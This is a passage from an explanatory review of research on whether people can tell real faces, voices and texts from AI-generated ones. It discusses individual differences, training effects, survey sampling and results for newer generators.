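Some people seem to have a lasting talent for spotting generated faces. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, developed a test in which people see a real face and a StyleGAN face side by side for 1.5 seconds and pick the real one. As in the paired test by Gray and colleagues, a tendency to answer "human" can't affect the score. They gave the test to 250 American adults aged 18 to 45 and invited them to repeat it a week later. Among the first 100 who did, the two scores correlated at 0.70, or 0.88 after correcting for measurement error. Guessing would have produced a correlation of about zero.

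The best predictor was object recognition, the ability to tell apart similar things of the same type. Chow and colleagues measured it with invented objects. In one task, participants memorised six objects and later picked them out from others. In another, they saw an object for a second or less and then had to find it among three. After correction for measurement error, object recognition explained 23% of the differences in how well people detected fakes, and 18.5% in a second study with 250 other people. The raw correlations were modest, at 0.22 and 0.20.

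Age, experience with AI, confidence and general intelligence did not predict the scores, although nobody in the sample was over 45. Face recognition did, but not once the researchers accounted for object recognition. Dunn, White and colleagues give face recognition more weight in *Too good to be true*. They found that 36 "super-recognizers", people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated volunteers by 7%. The two findings are compatible if super-recognizers are also unusually good at recognising objects.

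The strength of the link with object recognition is uncertain. Chow and colleagues repeat the analysis in their *Supplemental information* with the first 250 people they tested, including those who failed attention checks. This replaced only 32 participants in the first study, but the coefficient for object recognition fell from 0.49 to 0.17. The coefficient hardly changed in the second study.

These results are compatible with the finding that most of Frank and colleagues' participants were guessing. Chow and colleagues designed their test to bring out differences between people. They kept pairs that separated good performers from bad ones, and for the second study they dropped many of the hardest. They also didn't match the two faces in a pair for age, gender or ethnicity, whereas Nightingale and Farid had tried to match theirs for appearance. The average score in the second study was 65%,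 well above anything in the 2022 survey. In Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026), Gauthier calls the common message that people can't tell the difference misleading, because some people are very good at it. That is fair for the faces in this test, but it's not yet clear how many people could do as well with the most carefully screened fakes.

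Chow and colleagues expected their result to hold for similar faces but not necessarily for newer generators. A follow-up suggests that it holds for at least one newer generator. In *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent and predicted by object recognition ability* (2026), Gauthier compared webcam photographs with faces from ChatGPT-4o in two experiments, with 68 and 101 participants. Most participants could tell the two kinds of face apart, but many of them thought the generated ones were real. Those with better object recognition were more likely to identify correctly which kind was real.

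### Self-rated literacy and taught skill

The media literacy questionnaire asked participants to rate themselves, and their ratings may not reflect their actual skill. On critical prosuming, Chinese participants rated themselves 3.57 out of 5 on average and German participants 2.17, yet the Germans were more accurate with both audio and text. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, which makes the averages harder to compare.

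Studies disagree about whether people know how good they are at detection. Among Kim and Kim's phone users, confidence in detecting AI images correlated with accuracy at 0.41. Confidence and exposure to AI could account for about a fifth of the decline in accuracy with age. But participants gave these ratings after the test, so the ratings may just reflect how hard they had found it. Chow and colleagues found no reliable link between confidence and accuracy, and Miller and colleagues found that the most confident people made the most mistakes. In Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the super-recognizer study's researchers also report that most people overestimate their ability.

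Teaching may still help people detect generated images, even though correlations with self-rated literacy are low. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-minute lesson on 32 analysts working for the US government. An expert showed them 50 generated images and 7 real ones and pointed out typical flaws, such as distorted hands, waxy skin, objects that couldn't work and inconsistent shadows. The analysts judged about 40 images before the lesson and 40 afterwards, half of them real. Two groups saw the same two sets of images in opposite orders.

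Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4), mainly because analysts became 14.2 points better at recognising real images. Their own regression coefficients suggest a smaller gain. They imply the following accuracies:

| Group | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A first | 72% | 73% | +1 |
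| Set B first | 68% | 78% | +10 |

The reported 9 points are the difference between the two groups' changes, but both groups took the lesson, so the figure mostly reflects set A being easier than set B. Averaging the two changes cancels out the difficulty of the sets and gives a gain of about 5.5 points. By the same calculation, analysts improved by about 8 points on generated images and 3 points on real ones, so the gain came mainly from generated images. The same problem probably explains the 39.8-point improvement that Kamali and colleagues report for portraits.

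Their signal detection analysis averages over both groups and still shows an improvement after the lesson. Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while response bias did not change significantly. The analysts thus became better at telling the images apart, whereas a more suspicious person in the 2022 survey made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. Every group took the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

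Earlier training had less favourable results. In one experiment that Kamali and colleagues describe, training made people nearly 20 points better at recognising generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. In another, written checklists without example images made no significant difference.

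## What representative sampling adds, and whether the results hold for newer fakes

Most earlier studies of fake detection relied on people who were easy to recruit. The word "representative" in the title of Frank and colleagues' paper signals a different approach. Survey researchers distinguish three kinds of sample:

- **Probability sample:** researchers draw people at random from a population, and each person has a known chance of selection.
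- **Quota sample:** researchers select volunteers, often from a panel, so that the shares of men and women, age groups and so on match the population.
- **Convenience sample:** researchers take whoever is easy to reach, such as students, crowdworkers or visitors to a website.

The survey used a quota sample, so calculating how far its results are likely to be from the true population figures requires more assumptions than it would with a probability sample. Quotas for age and gender make a sample match the population on those traits, but people who sign up for online surveys may still differ from everyone else in other ways, such as how much time they spend online.

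### Who was in the sample

| | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 1,001 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Kept for analysis | 822 | 875 | 912 |
| Aged 18–34 | 21.3% | 21.2% | 41.6% |
| Aged 65 or older | 26.0% | 26.2% | 2.5% |
| Low education | 3.3% | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| High education | 54.3% | 31.7% | 66.7% |

The percentages describe the people kept for analysis. The figure of 922 for China in press releases about the survey is a misprint, since it would make the three groups add up to 2,619 instead of 2,609.

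Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fill all the quotas, especially in China, because online panels rarely reach older people and people with little education. They argue that the sample still fits its purpose because people mostly come across generated media on the internet. This is a fair reason to leave out people who are never online, but many older and less educated people use the internet without joining survey panels.

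Researchers can partly correct such gaps by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily. Frank and colleagues mention no weights, so the published accuracies are plain averages. Their regressions account for age and, for audio and images, education, but they did not combine the estimates with census figures to work out what a balanced sample would have scored.

The researchers also removed 393 people, or 13% of the sample. They dropped anyone whose completion time fell outside the 95% interval for that country and medium, and anyone who gave every item the same rating. If the time rule removed about 5% of participants, as a 95% interval would, then roughly 8% of all participants and 13% of Americans must have been removed for giving identical ratings. Removing them hardly affects overall accuracy, because a person who always answers "human" scores 50%, but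 it may have raised the detection rates. If the Americans removed for identical ratings had all answered "human", putting them back would lower the American detection rate for audio from 28% to about 24%.

### When the type of sample matters

*How Well Do My Results Generalize?* (Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek, 2019) compared Americans' answers about security and privacy from three sources: Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay), an online panel with census quotas, and a telephone sample. The MTurk workers' answers about their experiences, knowledge and sources of advice were closer to the population's than the panel's were. They represented people who were under 50 or had some college education well, but everyone else less well.

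Three years later, Tang, Birrell and Lerner, in *Replication*, could not reproduce the favourable result for MTurk, where the quality of answers had declined. Prolific, a newer platform for recruiting research participants, did well on questions about perceptions and experiences but not about knowledge. So a panel with quotas isn't automatically better than crowdworkers, and a platform's reputation can go out of date within a few years. However, both papers compared answers to questionnaires, and the ability to spot fakes may not follow the same pattern.

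An unbalanced sample gives a wrong average only if the over-represented people are more or less accurate than the rest. For any group, the error is roughly

(share in the sample − share in the population) × (accuracy of the group − accuracy of everyone else).

If either bracket is zero, the group causes no error. The survey's age results show how much the error can vary. A sample of only the youngest Germans would have scored about 68.6% for audio, 9 points above the actual average, but only 1.3 points above the average for images. The lack of older people in the Chinese sample probably caused little error too. The oldest Chinese participants had a predicted accuracy of 50.5% for text, compared with an average of 52.45%. Even if people aged 65 or older had made up a fifth of the sample, the average would have fallen by less than half a point. This estimate is rough because it rests on very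 few older people.

Representative sampling matters more when people can detect the fakes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reuse the data from Kim and Kim's portrait experiment, in which volunteers averaged 85%. Accuracy fell with age, from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 87.7% in their thirties, 80.5% in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties. If the five age groups had been the same size, the average would have been 79%, so the larger number of young volunteers raised it by about 6 points.

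Comparing the survey's face results with Nightingale and Farid's shows what the quota sample added, because participants in both studies judged portraits from the same collection. Nightingale and Farid's participants were MTurk workers, according to *Synthetic faces* (Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier abstract about the same experiment. Their accuracy (48.2%) and sensitivity (−0.09) were almost the same as those of the Americans in the survey (48.58% and about −0.11), so the broader sample confirmed the earlier result for StyleGAN2 faces.

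The crowdworkers answered "human" less often than the Americans in the survey. Judging by the percentages that Miller and colleagues calculated from the crowdworkers' answers, they recognised about 45% of the fakes, compared with 22% for the Americans. They also wrongly rejected more real faces, which is why the overall scores were the same. The different samples or the different procedures may have caused this difference in answers. Nightingale and colleagues first showed the crowdworkers a brief tutorial with examples of real and generated faces, and asked them to choose between two answers instead of using a seven-point scale.

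### A small sample of fakes

The survey's sample of fakes was much smaller than its sample of people. Across the three countries, it used 45 generated voice clips, 45 generated texts and 16 generated faces, all made by a single system for each medium and language. Recruiting more people would have given a more precise average for these items, but would not have made them more typical of fakes in general.

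Some images are reliably harder to judge than others. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reused 96 of the real photographs from Nightingale and Farid's collection. The share of people who judged each photograph correctly correlated at 0.66 between the two experiments. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), accuracy ranged from 26% for the most deceptive image to 87% for the least.

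If accuracy varies from face to face with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over 32 faces has a standard error of 10/√32, or about 1.8 points. That is more than twice the 0.6 to 0.8 points from the choice of participants. The American image score of 48.58% is reliably close to what Americans would score on these faces, but another 32 faces from the same collection could easily have given a score just above 50%.

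No calculation based on StyleGAN2 faces can show how well people detect the output of a different generator, so researchers have to test that separately.

### Newer generators aren't always harder to detect

Thorsten Holz, who co-wrote the survey, has since worked on such a test. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (October 2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues showed 524 Prolific users real photographs and faces from one of five generators. Two of the generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a diffusion model that anyone can download) and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5, are newer than any in the 2022 survey and work on different principles. Participants judged ten single faces and ten pairs, then took a short lesson and a second test. The table shows accuracy before the lesson. Where it gives a range, the two figures are for groups that later received different lessons.

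| Generator | Single faces | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5–58.0% | 62.0% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.1–65.3% | 66.5–67.5% |
| GRAM-HD, another GAN (2023) | 70.0–72.8% | 77.8–79.2% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1–82.0% | 80.8–89.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0–89.4% | 92.7–97.2% |

Images from the oldest generator, a GAN, were the hardest to detect. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of flaws each generator produces. Five annotators catalogued the flaws in 100 images per generator. More than half of the GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion images had an overly perfect, idealised look, which people notice at a glance. None of the GAN images had this look, and their flaws were mostly small and local, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merges with the skin.

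Another reason may be that participants noticed a difference in photographic style. All the real photographs came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection StyleGAN2 was trained on, so StyleGAN2 reproduces their cropping, lighting and general look, while GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion generated portraits from written prompts. The difference in style would have been smaller with other prompts or other real photographs.

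StyleGAN2 faces were easier to detect here than in the 2022 survey, where accuracy was 46–50%. Guo and colleagues describe the images in their catalogue as direct outputs without retouching, whereas Nightingale and Farid had removed faces with obvious flaws. The participants were also fairly young, with 38% aged 18 to 24, and the best-scoring 30% earned a bonus. Guo and colleagues list other experiments with untrained participants and StyleGAN2 faces, in which average accuracy ranged from 44.2% to 59.7%. Even for a single generator, accuracy depends heavily on the images, instructions and participants.

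The lessons helped most when they matched the generator. A video of one to three minutes about GPT-5's typical flaws, with five practice questions, raised accuracy on single GPT-5 faces from 82.0% to 93.9%. A five-minute lesson about all five generators left accuracy unchanged at about 75%. For Stable Diffusion, the general lesson lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%, because participants mistook more real photographs for fakes. When 342 participants returned five months later, accuracy had not declined significantly in any group. Everyone had taken a lesson, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. The main follow-up test reused images participants had already seen, but a test with new images gave similar results.

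### Why studies of new image generators disagree

These results are hard to reconcile with the common view that fakes keep getting harder to spot. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of security threats, states that the quality of fakes has outpaced people's ability to detect them in text, images, audio and video. Its evidence for images is a 2025 Microsoft study in which people identified generated images correctly 62% of the time. That accuracy may be too low for security purposes, but it is higher than the survey's participants achieved with images from a 2020 generator.

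Two experiments that asked ChatGPT to create new versions of Flickr-Faces-HQ photographs got opposite results. Kramer and colleagues write that ChatGPT passed their prompts to DALL-E, a separate diffusion model, whereas Kim and Kim used GPT-4o's built-in image generation. Kim and colleagues report that people recognised 85% of the generated portraits in Kim and Kim's experiment, which also included some from Imagen 3. Kramer and colleagues' 110 participants recognised only about 20% of the generated images and judged 62% of the real photographs correctly. Their overall accuracy was 43% and their sensitivity was −0.50, well below what the 2022 survey found for StyleGAN2.

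The different generators may account for part of the gap, but how the images and participants were prepared probably mattered too. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour temperature, saturation, brightness, contrast and blur of each generated image by hand to match the real photograph, but did not alter the faces. These adjustments would have removed much of the polished look that gives such images away. Kim and Kim's participants practised on four images and learned the right answers before the test. Kim and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to the narrow and clean task. They also suggest that people may be learning what generated images look like, though they cannot test this with their data.

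Selecting the images has a similar effect. Pavão ran each prompt several times in Midjourney v7, a commercial image generator, and kept the most realistic results. The 165 volunteers, most of them recruited through personal and professional networks, averaged 54%. Australian National University notes that the researchers in the super-recognizer experiment screened out obvious flaws beforehand. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* reports that the 89 people of ordinary ability scored 50.7%. Pavão argues that hand-picking is justified because people who post generated images also choose their best ones. That is a good reason to test selected images, especially when studying fraud, since a fraudster needs only one convincing portrait. But the results then describe a generator's best output, not the typical image people come across.

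Accuracy also depends on the generator. In the experiment with landscapes, buildings and interiors from Ramos's review, participants recognised 64% of the generated images overall but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev. Averages across many studies hide such differences. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers in a meta-analysis, and Kim and colleagues describe the pooled accuracy as near chance. Accuracy for individual generators can still differ from that average, and most of the face studies used older GANs.

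Ramos did not pool the results of the 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 because they were too different. He concludes that people are generally not reliably better than chance. In 17 of the studies, with 2,285 participants in total, researchers doubted that people could beat chance. In six, with 916 participants, researchers reported that they could. Of the 34 accuracy estimates, eight were significantly above 50% and one was significantly below.

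This count may understate how well people detect fakes. Ramos calculated the margins of error as if each participant had made only one judgment, though many made dozens. As a result, two raters who identified 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements in applications to a physical therapy programme count as indistinguishable from chance.

### Voices and text

Voices were the easiest medium to classify in the review. In all three voice studies, accuracy was significantly above 50%, compared with three of the seven image results and two of the 24 text results. In one of the voice studies, 36 Korean listeners classified 75% of the voices correctly.

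The largest of the three, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), tested imitations of particular people's voices. Listeners recognised a generated voice as generated only about 60% of the time, and they judged the clone and the real voice to belong to the same person about 80% of the time. Both judgments matter in a fraudulent phone call, but a listener can think that a voice sounds like a certain person and still suspect that it is artificial. The 80% figure is sometimes misquoted as the share of clones that listeners mistook for real recordings.

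Ivory and colleagues found voices harder to judge than faces. Their published percentages imply accuracy of about 54% for voices and 65% for faces. Accuracy in the newer voice results ranges from just above chance to about 75%, compared with 51–59% in the 2022 survey. These results don't show a steady decline in people's ability, but the tasks differed too much to rule one out. The survey's American participants heard essentially one speaker reading aloud, whereas the newer clones imitate many people.

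Results for text have changed least. The survey's participants scored 51–54% on short news items by GPT-3, and several larger studies in Ramos's review found similar results with newer models. For instance, 151 consumers correctly judged 53% of restaurant reviews, and 565 Americans did no better than chance at telling social media bots from people. The exceptions suggest that the type of text matters. In one study, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of 66% of narrative texts, while in another, 20 language instructors recognised only 28% of machine translations into Arabic.

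Expectations may matter too. In a small experiment with 21 women, those who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, versus 52% for those who did not. Participants in the 2022 survey were all told to expect machine-made texts, and their accuracy was still close to 50%. But they read finished paragraphs and could not ask questions, as people in a conversation can.
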